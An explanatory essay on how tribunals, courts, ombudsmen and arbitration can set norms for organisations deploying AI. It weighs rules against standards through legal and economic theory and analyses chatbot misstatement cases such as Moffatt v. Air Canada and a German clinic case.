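# Governing AI deployment through tribunals, ombudsmen, arbitration and courts

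## How the decision of one dispute can set a norm for others

Organisations use artificial intelligence to answer customers, screen job applicants, direct workers and decide applications for credit or public benefits. Someone harmed by one of these systems can often take the dispute to a tribunal, arbitrator, ombudsman or court, and whoever decides it must work out what the organisation owed them. Legislatures are also writing general laws on AI, but these can take years to pass and longer to apply. Can organisations use rulings in individual disputes to learn what they may do with AI sooner than they would from a statute?

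Some practitioners expect decisions in individual disputes to set norms for AI. Dorrell (2026), of the consultancy Frontier Economics, argues in *The next stage of AI will be litigated in the courts* that where business practice changes faster than compliance standards, courts and tribunals end up deciding what counts as reasonable conduct. In Barrister Magazine's *AI disputes in 2026*, the lawyer Andrew Woolsey also expects litigation to settle many questions that legislation leaves open, but he cautions that case law grows one dispute at a time, often over many years, while AI can change within months. These are predictions, and decided cases are better evidence.

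Most of those cases concern deployers, the organisations that use AI systems on customers, workers or citizens. The developer is the company that built the system, and one firm can be both. Often, though, an airline or an employer licenses its system from a software company, and the person harmed has dealt only with the airline or the employer. The claim starts there, even if the error came from training data that the deployer never saw. Woolsey expects courts to have trouble tracing such errors to their source, and thinks future disputes may depend more on the deployer's own choices, such as whether it tested the system before launch and trained its staff to use it.

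### Advance rules and case-by-case decisions

A legislature or regulator can make an advance ("ex ante") rule, which sets a general requirement before anyone acts. In case-by-case ("ex post") adjudication, someone decides a single dispute after the event, and others infer the norm from the reasons given.

Legal theorists draw a related distinction between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when they get their content: a rule gets it before people act, and a standard only afterwards, when someone applies it. "Standard" here means a legal test such as "reasonable care", not a technical standard issued by an engineering body.

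A legislature worried about airline chatbots that misstate fares could set a rule requiring every airline to test its chatbot monthly. Each airline would know its duty from the day the law applied, and an inspector would need only the test log. But an airline could comply by running the tests and ignoring the results, and one that checked every conversation as it happened would still break the law if it skipped the monthly test.

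The legislature could instead order airlines to take reasonable care that the chatbot is accurate. A judge applying that standard would probably blame the airline that ignored its test results and excuse the one that checked every conversation, but neither airline could be sure of this in advance. Nobody would have an authoritative answer on how many questions a test should include, or how quickly the airline must correct a known error, until a customer brought a claim. A customer did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund.

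A statute can therefore be passed early and still leave deployers waiting to learn what it requires, if the legislature writes a standard and leaves its content to the courts. Kaplow separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, so a rule can be simple or complicated. "Test monthly" is a simple rule and a forty-page testing protocol would be a complicated one, but an airline could read either before switching on its chatbot. Timing also affects how much rules and standards cost to make and to follow, which is a large part of the case for choosing one over the other.

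Each ruling adds some content to a standard. How much the next deployer can rely on it depends on who gave the ruling.

### The forums

A tribunal is a specialised body that decides a limited class of disputes with simpler procedure than a court. The Canadian tribunal that heard the chatbot claim works mostly online. Its *Small Claims* page lists a limit of 5,000 Canadian dollars for most claims. According to the Provincial Court of British Columbia, the two sides first try to reach agreement on their own, then with help from the tribunal's staff, and a tribunal member may decide the case if both attempts fail. A settlement at either stage ends the dispute without a decision on the law, so other deployers learn nothing from it. Members can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and they decide most disputes from written material alone. The winner can file the tribunal's order with the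 Provincial Court to give it the force of a court order.

Labour tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers over matters such as dismissal and pay; in Germany they are full courts with their own appeals. In arbitration, a private person or panel decides a dispute under a contract, such as a union's collective agreement with an employer or the terms a customer accepted when opening an account. In China, labour arbitration is instead a public stage that comes before court. An ombudsman is an independent official or office that investigates complaints and recommends redress, or in some schemes orders it. Equality bodies are public authorities that deal with discrimination, and their powers range from giving advice to deciding cases.

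Details differ by country, and among ombudsmen by scheme, but the usual position is as follows.

| Forum | Who may bring a case | Who decides | What they can order | Are reasons published? | Whom the decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-claims tribunal | People and businesses with claims under a money limit | Usually one tribunal member or judge | Payment; sometimes an order to do or stop something | Varies; in British Columbia yes, except for default decisions | The parties |
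| Labour tribunal | Workers, employers and, in some countries, unions | A professional judge, often with lay members from both sides of industry | Compensation or back pay; in some countries reinstatement | Varies; more often on appeal | The parties; appeal rulings may also bind lower labour tribunals |
| Arbitrator | A party to the contract, or a union under a collective agreement | A private person or panel | Usually money; in labour cases also reinstatement | Seldom in consumer cases; some labour awards | The parties |
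| Ombudsman or equality body | The person affected, often after complaining to the organisation; some offices open cases themselves | The official and staff, or a board | Usually a recommendation; some can order redress or prohibit a practice | Often, as reports or summaries | Nobody, if it only recommends; otherwise the parties |
| Ordinary court | Anyone with a legal claim; in some countries associations too | One or more judges; in some US cases a jury | Damages, injunctions, annulment of an official decision | Usually for the highest courts, selectively below | The parties; in common-law countries a higher court's ruling also binds lower courts |

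Publication matters as much as legal force, because deployers cannot follow a ruling they cannot read. Germany has put selected rulings of its highest courts online for free since 2010, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *National case law Germany*. Italy also has several case-law websites, but one main section of the supreme court's site, on current cases, is open only to the lawyers taking part in them, according to the portal's *National case law Italy*. The Canadian tribunal publishes its reasoned decisions but not the many default decisions it makes every day when the other side fails to respond. A company that ignored a claim about its AI system could therefore lose without a published decision for other companies to read.

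### Binding and persuasive precedent

A past decision is a binding precedent if later decision-makers in the same system must follow it, and a persuasive one if they may choose whether to follow it. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that some decisions only give good grounds for believing that the law is as the court described it, while a binding decision becomes part of the law. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, later courts must therefore follow a binding decision even if they think it wrong.

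A court must follow the rulings of the courts above it but not those of lower courts. In the United States, for example, a federal trial judge must apply the rulings of the appeal court for their region. Most appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions and overrule them only in limited circumstances.

Most cases create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and disagree about what happened. If a passenger testifies that a chatbot promised a refund and the airline denies it, the judge only has to choose between two accounts, and other airlines learn nothing about their duties. A case can set a precedent only if the parties dispute the law, as when the airline admits what the chatbot wrote but argues that it owes nothing.

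When a decision binds later courts, only its ruling on the disputed legal point does so. Lawyers call this ruling the *ratio decidendi*, and the judge's other remarks *obiter dicta*. Judges rarely state the ratio outright, so later readers have to reconstruct it and decide how general it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with a case in which a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. That ruling could be read to cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure if its maker is careless. A ruling on an airline's chatbot could likewise be read to cover only chatbots, everything on a company's website, or every automated statement a business makes to a customer.

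A later court can also distinguish a binding precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ. The court's narrower ruling must keep the elements of the earlier one, add the new fact, and still support the earlier result. For instance, after a decision that businesses must pay for their chatbots' errors, another court might make an exception where a prominent warning had directed the customer to the correct page. Deployers would then have a more precise norm, but only because a second customer went to court.

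A dispute that did not involve AI shows how this works near the bottom of the court hierarchy. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Reshaur v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2024), a passenger who had missed a connection claimed, among other things, the fixed compensation that Canadian regulations provide for delays. The tribunal can hear claims for debt or damages, and its members had for years treated this compensation as damages without any airline objecting. In October 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in another case that the compensation was not damages. Eric Regehr, the tribunal member hearing the claim, asked both sides how that ruling affected it. He accepted the Supreme Court's conclusion but found that the tribunal still had power over the claim, because the airline's contract incorporated the regulations and so made the compensation a debt.

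Regehr treated his colleagues' decisions differently. He agreed with the outcome of one earlier case but rejected its reasoning, and noted that the tribunal's other decisions did not bind him. He gave no weight to a recent default decision that supported the passenger, because its reasoning was very brief and the airline in that case had made no argument. WestJet also argued that a federal agency was the better place for such claims in general. Regehr answered that he had no authority to make a general order and could decide only the dispute in front of him.

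The chatbot ruling came from this tribunal. It does not bind the next tribunal member who hears a chatbot claim in British Columbia, or a judge in Ontario or England, though any of them may find it convincing.

### Consistent case law in Germany and Italy

In civil-law systems, which cover most of continental Europe, the main source of law is the written code. Judges justify their decisions by the statute and use earlier rulings as evidence of what it means. According to *National legislation Germany*, which Germany supplied to the European e-Justice Portal, case law is in principle not a source of law there, although it is important in practice. Only certain decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court have the force of law. That court's decisions bind all lower courts, according to Georgetown Law Library's *German Legal Research Guide*.

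For everything else, the highest courts in the appeal system keep rulings consistent. Claudia Holland, of the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, describes how the German federal courts, as the final instance, keep the interpretation of the law uniform across the country. Italy's Court of Cassation, which sits above the courts of appeal, has the same task. According to Gaboardi (2025), it checks that the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not usually re-examine the facts. No general rule obliges an Italian trial judge to follow its rulings in later cases, but a judge who departs from a settled line of them gives the losing side a good ground of appeal.

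Legal systems differ in how many rulings it takes to set a norm. In a common-law country, one ruling from a high enough court is sufficient. In countries such as Germany, where judges rely on consistent case law, a norm becomes firm when several courts have agreed or the highest court has ruled, so the first German ruling on a new use of AI does not bind other courts. On questions of EU law, including data protection, courts in EU member states must follow the interpretation of the Court of Justice of the European Union. In China, courts and agencies also publish "typical cases", which are decided disputes that serve as models for similar ones but are not formally binding.

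The common-law and civil-law traditions differ least in the forums that ordinary people use most. Neither a small-claims decision in British Columbia nor a local court's judgment in Germany has any formal effect on people outside the case.

### Four tests for a forum

Whether a forum can produce workable norms for deployers depends on how quickly it decides disputes, how clearly it states the norm, how far the norm applies beyond the parties, and how well it covers the harms that matter.

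Speed is the time from the harm to a ruling with reasons, and then to a ruling that others have to follow. The fair comparison is with the time a statute takes from proposal to the day its duties apply. Official deadlines are a poor guide to how long a ruling takes. In the WestJet case, the airline argued that the federal agency was faster because the law required mediation within 30 days of a complaint and a decision within 60 days of failed mediation. The passenger replied that nothing showed the agency was meeting those deadlines. Regehr, who decided the case, found it unnecessary to settle the point. He issued his decision exactly two years after the missed connection.

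A norm is clear if a deployer can read the ruling and know what to change. The finding that "the company did not take reasonable care" gives other deployers little guidance. They can learn much more from a finding that a correct page elsewhere on the website does not excuse a chatbot's wrong answer, and this finding will stay useful when the company replaces the chatbot with a newer model. A ruling about one testing method may go out of date with the technology.

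A decision's influence beyond its own dispute depends partly on the formal rules of precedent and partly on whether other deployers, their lawyers and later judges take notice of it. A widely read ruling with only persuasive authority may change more conduct than a binding ruling on a narrow point.

Coverage is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the cases that reach a forum give no information about those that don't. The Canadian tribunal cannot hear defamation claims, so someone whom a chatbot falsely described as a criminal would have to go elsewhere. It also cannot award enough money to compensate someone fully for a lost career. And a job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved, in which case no forum will hear the complaint, however fast and clear its rulings are.

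## When case-by-case decisions should work better than advance rules

Working out what the law requires of a chatbot or a screening program costs money. Under a rule, a legislature or regulator does most of that work once. Under a standard, each deployer does some of it when deciding how to behave, and a judge does more in every dispute. Kaplow therefore expects rules to cost more to create and standards to cost more to interpret and apply. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how many decisions the law will govern.

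### The cost of a rule and the cost of a standard

Suppose a law governs N acts. An act is one occasion on which a deployer must decide what the law allows, such as when it changes what its chatbot may tell customers about refunds. A rule costs F to write and r each time someone applies it, so the total is F + rN. A standard costs next to nothing to write, but each act costs s in legal advice and guesswork. A share q of the acts also leads to rulings that cost j each, so the total is (s + qj)N. The rule is cheaper when N exceeds F / (s + qj − r).

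In an invented example, a detailed rule for customer chatbots costs 10 million dollars to write and 20 dollars per act to follow. Under a standard of reasonable care, each act costs 30 dollars in advice, and one act in 1,000 leads to a ruling that costs 20,000 dollars, which adds an average of 20 dollars per act. The standard therefore costs 50 dollars per act, 30 more than the rule, so the rule recovers the cost of writing it after about 333,000 acts.

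With AI, the technology may make the rule in the example obsolete before then, or early rulings may settle what the standard means.

| Invented case | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 acts, nothing changes | 20 million | 25 million |
| The rule becomes obsolete after 200,000 acts | 14 million | 10 million |
| 500,000 acts, but rulings settle the standard after 100,000 | 20 million | 13 million |

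If the rule lasts for only 200,000 acts, writing it costs 50 dollars per act, not counting the cost of following it. If a legislature replaced the rule at the same price every 200,000 acts, the total cost of its rules would always exceed that of the standard, however many deployers there were.

In the last case, deployers pay 50 dollars per act until judges have issued 100 rulings. After that they can look up the answer, and an act costs 20 dollars, as it would under the rule. By then deployers have spent 3 million dollars more than they would have under the rule, but nobody has spent 10 million on drafting, so the standard permanently saves 7 million. This saving depends on deployers being able to read the rulings and on the rulings being consistent. If the parties settle most of the 100 disputes, or the judges contradict each other, the next deployer will still have to pay for advice and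 guess.

In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Kaplow accepts that a standard can become almost a rule. He describes a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. The law would be a rule if it listed the substances. But if everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost as if it contained the list. A series of published rulings could similarly make clear what counts as reasonable care in running a chatbot. So could guidance from a regulator, probably for less than the 2 million dollars that 100 rulings cost in the example.

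These sums include legal costs but not harm. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which usually favours rules. If uncertainty about the standard caused an extra 10 dollars of harm per act, the rule would pay for itself after 250,000 acts instead of 333,000.

These calculations also assume that the rule-maker knows what the rule should contain. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, instead model an agency that does not know what precautions cost each firm. Under a standard, the agency can watch what firms do, infer their costs and then set a more suitable requirement, although firms that guessed wrong must pay to adjust. Standards do better than rules when compliance costs are very uncertain and adjustment is cheap. Both conditions are plausible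 for a chatbot whose operator can change its instructions in an afternoon. Adjustment would cost much more for an employer that had reorganised its recruitment around a screening program.

Kotowski and colleagues find that firms that are large relative to their market will exploit this process by choosing their conduct partly to influence the eventual standard. If the largest airlines all tested their chatbots once a year, a judge might well conclude that a yearly test was reasonable. Firms cannot influence an existing rule this way, though they can lobby the people who draft it.

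A standard also does not guarantee a careful look at the facts. Kaplow points out that the parties to an ordinary negligence dispute over modest sums will not commission numerous expert studies, and that the adjudicator will not spend long on every possible consideration. A tribunal member who decides a claim for a few hundred dollars from written material is unlikely to hear an engineer explain how often a chatbot needs testing. The ruling can settle who should pay for a wrong answer, but it is a poor source of technical requirements.

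### Who knows, who pays and who sues

In the example, one act in 1,000 reached a ruling regardless of the harm. In real disputes that rate varies, and a deployer that expects no claims has little financial reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) names four factors that determine whether the threat of paying for harm works better than safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that caused the harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

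Companies that deploy chatbots often know more than regulators about the chatbots' mistakes, which favours liability over advance rules. An airline can read its own logs to see which questions its chatbot gets wrong, while a regulator would have to ask for the logs. With hiring software, the regulator may know more. If a program rejected older applicants slightly too often, an employer with 50 applicants could hardly tell from its own records, but a regulator with the records of 200 employers could detect it. When a deployer licenses a system it cannot inspect, the developer may know more than both the deployer and the regulator.

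Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm as well as the size of the company. Any airline can refund a fare, but a small company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could face claims worth many times its assets. Since the company cannot lose more than it has, the threat of liability is too weak to make it take enough care. Regulation can require it to take precautions before anyone is hurt.

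Liability deters companies least when few victims sue. Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly promises 1,000 customers a 300-dollar refund each, so that they lose 300,000 dollars in total, and only 20 bring a claim. The airline pays 6,000 dollars. Leaving aside legal fees and reputation, it has no financial reason to spend 50,000 dollars fixing the chatbot, although that would save its customers six times as much. The share who sue could be far smaller among rejected job applicants, who may not know that a program assessed them.

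Liability costs little to administer when harm is rare, because nobody spends anything until there is a dispute, whereas inspectors must visit even careful companies. But software repeats its errors, so one faulty setting can affect 10,000 people in the same way. A single inspection then costs less than thousands of separate claims, unless the company compensates everyone in response to one ruling.

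Under these conditions, liability is easiest to justify when a solvent company gives a customer a wrong answer that costs them enough money to notice, and hardest when a system has a small bias that its victims cannot see. That broadly matches Shavell's conclusion about accidents, which is that liability should be the main control on activities behind typical injury claims, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation.

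Shavell (1984) did not think that governments had to choose between regulating in advance and holding injurers liable afterward. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* shows that neither alone normally reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little about the risk and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. For example, a regulator could require a basic test of every chatbot, and a court could still hold an airline liable if its chatbot passed but the airline ignored an error that customers had reported.

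### Problems in which everything affects everything else

Shavell's conditions concern how deployers will respond to the threat of a ruling. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether a judge can sensibly decide some problems at all. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) defines adjudication as a process that assures those affected a chance to participate by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. He considers a task unsuitable for adjudication if this kind of participation would lose its meaning.

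Arguing a case before a court loses its meaning in what Fuller calls "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the decision affects all the others. In one of his examples, a collector left her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying who should get which. A museum that receives the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so the lawyers have no single issue to argue about. In another example, a court sets all prices. Raising the price of aluminium would change demand for steel, plastics and wood, which would affect other prices in turn. A rise of four cents would also affect different people from a rise of three cents, so the court could not settle in advance whom it should hear. Fuller considers this shifting set of affected people a deeper difficulty than their number.

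A customer's claim over a wrong chatbot answer is well suited to adjudication on this test because it has two sides and one main issue that both can address. A dispute over how a program ranks 1,000 applicants for 20 interviews is less suited. If a tribunal ordered the employer to give less weight to career breaks, some applicants would move up the list and others would lose their interviews without a hearing. A second tribunal might then change the weight given to qualifications and partly undo the first order's effect. Either tribunal could still find that the employer had discriminated against one applicant and award compensation, since that would not require redesigning the ranking.

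Some disputes that look simple also have these wider effects. Fuller imagines a court that finds a railway negligent because it did not build an underpass at a particular crossing. If nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others, the railway must now build underpasses along the whole line, and the construction might kill more people than the underpasses save. A ruling that a bank was careless to reject a loan without human review could have a similar effect. If the bank's reviewers made more mistakes than its program, reviewing every application would leave more people wrongly rejected. Those people would not be in court, and the applicant who brought the case would have no reason to raise the problem.

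Fuller partly answers this objection. He thinks almost every case has some effects of this kind, so the question is how large they are. Courts can also deal with them over time if they treat precedents flexibly and revise them when new problems appear. The next bank could prove that its reviewers did worse than its program, and the judge could narrow the earlier ruling. But a standard cannot adapt quickly and also settle early. Until that later case, nobody knows how far the first ruling goes, and each time a court reopens the issue, deployers go back from 20 dollars per act to 50 in the invented figures.

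Fuller sees direction by a manager and contract as the only two suitable ways to solve strongly polycentric problems. Opponents of case-by-case law therefore cannot simply use his argument to support a statute. Legislators who fixed the weights in every hiring program would have to deal with the same interacting effects as a judge. Fuller's argument gives more support to an agency that can keep adjusting its requirements, or to an agreement between an employer and a union.

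### The unrepresentative case

Even a simple dispute between two sides can produce a bad general norm. Lawyers have traditionally thought that judges make better law because they can see how it would work for real people. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes considered it a merit of the common law that it decides the case first and finds the principle afterwards. *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) argues that this traditional view may be mistaken. A ruling's reasons will govern many later disputes, but the judge has only one in view, and it may differ from most of the others. Having to decide that case can also make it seem more typical than it is.

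Holmes worried that "great" cases and "hard" cases make bad law, because their striking facts draw judges towards results that work badly for other people. Schauer thinks ordinary cases may do almost as much damage, since judges focus on the facts of those cases too. He says the problem arises whenever a decision places at least some constraint on later ones, even without strict precedent.

If the first chatbot claim in a country comes from a customer who asked a plain question about a fare and got a wrong answer, the judge might hold that a business must honour whatever its chatbot writes. The next claim might come from someone who spent an hour coaxing the chatbot into offering a free flight. Under the first ruling, that customer would get the flight unless the second judge made an exception.

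Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, applies Schauer's argument to lawsuits over generative AI. Most of the early lawsuits she examined were copyright claims, and similar claims were concentrated in a few courts. A judge might hear three nearly identical class actions against the same local technology company and issue a ruling that affects many people who took no part in them. But she notes that lawsuits can also force the disclosure of information about private AI systems and draw policymakers' attention to concrete harms. A legislature could use that information even if the ruling set a poor norm.

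Schauer's argument drew two replies in the same journal. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds his account of the risks very persuasive but suspects he is too severe on the common law overall. Rachlinski (2006), in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, argues that neither courts nor legislatures are better in general. Judges may miss patterns across many cases, while legislators may miss important differences between individuals and fail to imagine how people will use a law. For example, the US Congress wrote the RICO statute to fight the mafia, but claimants later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Rachlinski also thinks courts are more likely to produce simple rules, which would help deployers who need to know what to change.

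One of Rachlinski's examples, which is especially relevant to automated decisions, involves a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is right 90 per cent of the time. Many people assume that someone who tests positive has a 90 per cent chance of being ill, but the true figure is about 1 per cent, because roughly 100 healthy people test positive for every sick one. If a program that flags benefit fraud were equally accurate and fraud were equally rare, a judge with one flagged claimant in court could easily treat the flag as strong evidence of guilt. An official who looked at all 1,000 claimants would see about 100 honest people under suspicion. People do much better with numbers of cases than with percentages, so the judge might avoid the error if a lawyer presented the figures that way, but a claimant without a lawyer probably would not know to do so.

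Schauer later extended his criticism to advance rules. In *The Trouble with Cases*, he and Zeckhauser observe that legislatures and regulators increasingly act after notorious events, which are often unrepresentative too. Officials, like other people, judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. This weakens the argument for replacing courts with legislation, since a statute passed after one AI scandal may fit other systems badly. A mistake in the statute also applies to everyone at once, whereas a small-claims tribunal's mistake binds only two parties. A supreme court's mistake has a reach closer to that of a statute.

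Rachlinski expects legislatures to respond to new issues faster than courts, because legislatures can take up any subject they like while judges must wait for someone to bring a case. This argument is only about how soon each can start, and we would need measurements to know how long each takes to finish.

### Arguments for leaving AI to general law

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI, and they mainly favour existing law and the courts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, argued for incremental adjudication in *A Common Law for the Age of AI* (2019). In a passage that Solow-Niederman quotes, he argues that common-law ideas tend to shape how elites and the wider public discuss social and economic dealings, and how public agencies analyse the problems they are supposed to reduce. If he is right, a ruling can influence deployers it could not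 bind. For example, a regulator that read several rulings on chatbots might adopt their account of what a careful business does.

But regulators could also miss the harms that courts miss. Solow-Niederman notes that American courts tend to dismiss privacy claims unless the claimants can describe a concrete enough injury. In 2023, for example, a court dismissed the privacy claims in a lawsuit against the software company GitHub because the claimants had not identified the specific sensitive information at issue. An agency that took its idea of harm from such rulings might overlook damage that is small for each person but large in total. Cuéllar's argument works best where courts already recognise the injury, as they do when a customer loses money by relying on a false statement.

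As the EU prepared to roll out its AI Act, Yang and Zhang (2024) argued in Project Syndicate that case-by-case decisions under the common law might deal with generative AI more effectively than the Act. Their main example was copyright, where artists, authors and publishers were suing companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. They conceded that litigation is expensive and often lasts for years, which makes the EU's approach look more forward-looking.

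Copyright is an unusually favourable example for the courts because the defendants can pay, and many of the claimants are organised, have lawyers and know which works are theirs. On Shavell's conditions, liability should work fairly well there, but less well for a tenant or a job applicant who has lost an opportunity and has no idea why. Many of the copyright suits also concern how developers trained their models, so an employer will not learn from the rulings how to use a screening program. The example supports leaving some AI disputes to the courts, but not the claim that courts would do better than the Act across all the uses it covers.

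The most sweeping argument is in *Law Proofing the Future*, in which Gregory Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, opposes most new statutes aimed at particular technologies. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people admire an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He thinks existing contract, injury and fraud law can handle most of the problems that new technologies cause.

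Dickinson argues that regulators lack the detailed, local and changing information they would need to write good rules for AI. He also expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules, because they are well organised and the public is not. And the procedures for amending a rule can be so burdensome that an agency leaves it alone after the technology has changed, a problem Dickinson calls "ossification". This corresponds to the invented rule that became obsolete after 200,000 acts. A general ban on misleading customers, however, would still apply after another technology replaced chatbots.

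The argument about influence is less one-sided than Dickinson suggests, since Kotowski and colleagues found that large firms can also shape a standard through their own conduct. Companies that face many similar claims can also settle the ones they expect to lose. Precedents can become rigid if courts read them strictly, as Fuller warned. Legislatures also make general law. They passed many of the laws against discrimination that a rejected applicant would rely on, so Dickinson's preference for general law is compatible with much legislation.

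The more serious objection is that general law does not help applicants who do not know that a program rejected them. A statute could require employers to disclose that they use such a program and to keep records of its decisions. Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible, but wants it to be rare, modest and general. A duty to disclose could meet that description. It would allow applicants to bring cases to a tribunal without requiring the legislature to predict how hiring software will develop.

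## Small claims and consumer suits over what chatbots say

Unlike many rejected job applicants, a customer misinformed by a chatbot has seen the answer, can take a screenshot of it and knows whose website it came from. If general law can deal with new technology without new statutes, as Dickinson expects, it should be able to handle these complaints. Since 2024, adjudicators in Canada, Germany and China have applied general law to false statements by chatbots and AI search summaries. They have mostly held companies responsible for what their own chatbots tell customers about the business, but they disagree about responsibility for general assistants that answer questions on any subject.

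### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay the refund.

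Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. The decision lists five things Moffatt had to prove: that the airline owed them a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline gave it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss.

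Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's answer was misleading because it contradicted the airline's own page, and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but it did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the website against another. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable for the same reason. Rivers also believed that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, since Moffatt had asked about fares before booking and pursued the refund diligently.

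Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in the chatbot's replies. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. A California statute, AB 316, has since ruled out a similar defence.

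The airline lost partly because it supplied little evidence. It told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. It relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its flights, but did not provide the relevant part, so Rivers found that it had not proved any contractual defence. It gave a boilerplate denial of all of Moffatt's allegations but did not say what the bereavement fare would have been. Moffatt testified that an employee had quoted about 380 Canadian dollars each way by telephone. Rivers inferred that the airline had no evidence of a different fare and accepted the figure.

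Two tickets at 380 dollars each would have cost 979.48 dollars with charges and taxes. Rivers subtracted this from the 1,630.36 dollars that he said Moffatt had paid, which gave damages of 650.88 dollars. Interest and tribunal fees brought the order to 812.02 dollars. But the two ticket prices in the decision, 794.98 and 845.38 dollars, add up to 1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have received ten dollars too little. Moffatt had used the right total, but Rivers replaced it with the wrong one. The error hardly matters, but it fits Kaplow's point that nobody spends long on a dispute over a modest sum.

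Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision added. Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, called it an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed automated tools. Hedley (2024), writing to other private-law scholars in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases.

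The weakest part of Moffatt v. Air Canada is the finding of negligence. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, had no evidence about how the airline had tested its chatbot, so he never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. If Air Canada had proved that it checked the chatbot's answers every week, negligence would have been harder to decide. Other deployers can learn from the decision that they are responsible for their chatbots' answers, but not what precautions would satisfy a tribunal or whether a well-drafted contract term would have protected the airline.

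### The clinic's chatbot

In April 2025 the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic, gave false qualifications for the two doctors who run it. When someone asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two further questions it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", neither of which is a recognised title in Germany. Consumers there expect a specialist to have completed further training and passed an examination, and neither doctor had done so.

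Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent the clinic a warning letter a week later. The clinic switched off the chatbot and had it changed, adding an instruction to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The clinic admitted the error but would not pay 260 euros for the letter or sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the error recurred, and the association then sued.

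German law allows registered consumer associations to bring such claims without showing that any customer lost money. This avoids one of the problems Shavell identified with liability, that too few victims sue. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm upheld the whole claim on 12 May 2026. These cases begin in a higher regional court, which otherwise mostly hears appeals, so the first judgment in the dispute carried more weight than a local court's would have.

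The association relied on the German Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct. The clinic argued that the answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human had decided what it would say. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's web pages and standard answers, which contained no false statements about the doctors.

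The judges replied that "conduct" in the Act includes the use of technical means. They relied on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated contracts generated by a computer program as the conduct of the company that offered the program. That program assembled text that people had written in advance. The Hamm judges accepted that the chatbot might work differently, but thought this did not matter because neither program needed a human decision for each use. The clinic had decided to put the chatbot on its website and had set the limits on its answers. Its quick repair after the complaint proved that it could control those answers, and it was also responsible for its contractor.

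The comparison with the contract program is not entirely convincing, because a company can read prewritten clauses before a customer sees them. The argument from control is stronger, although the clinic's ability to block a known error does not prove that it could have predicted the error. Whether it could have done so does not matter under the court's main reasoning, because the association wanted an order against future misleading statements, which requires no proof of carelessness.

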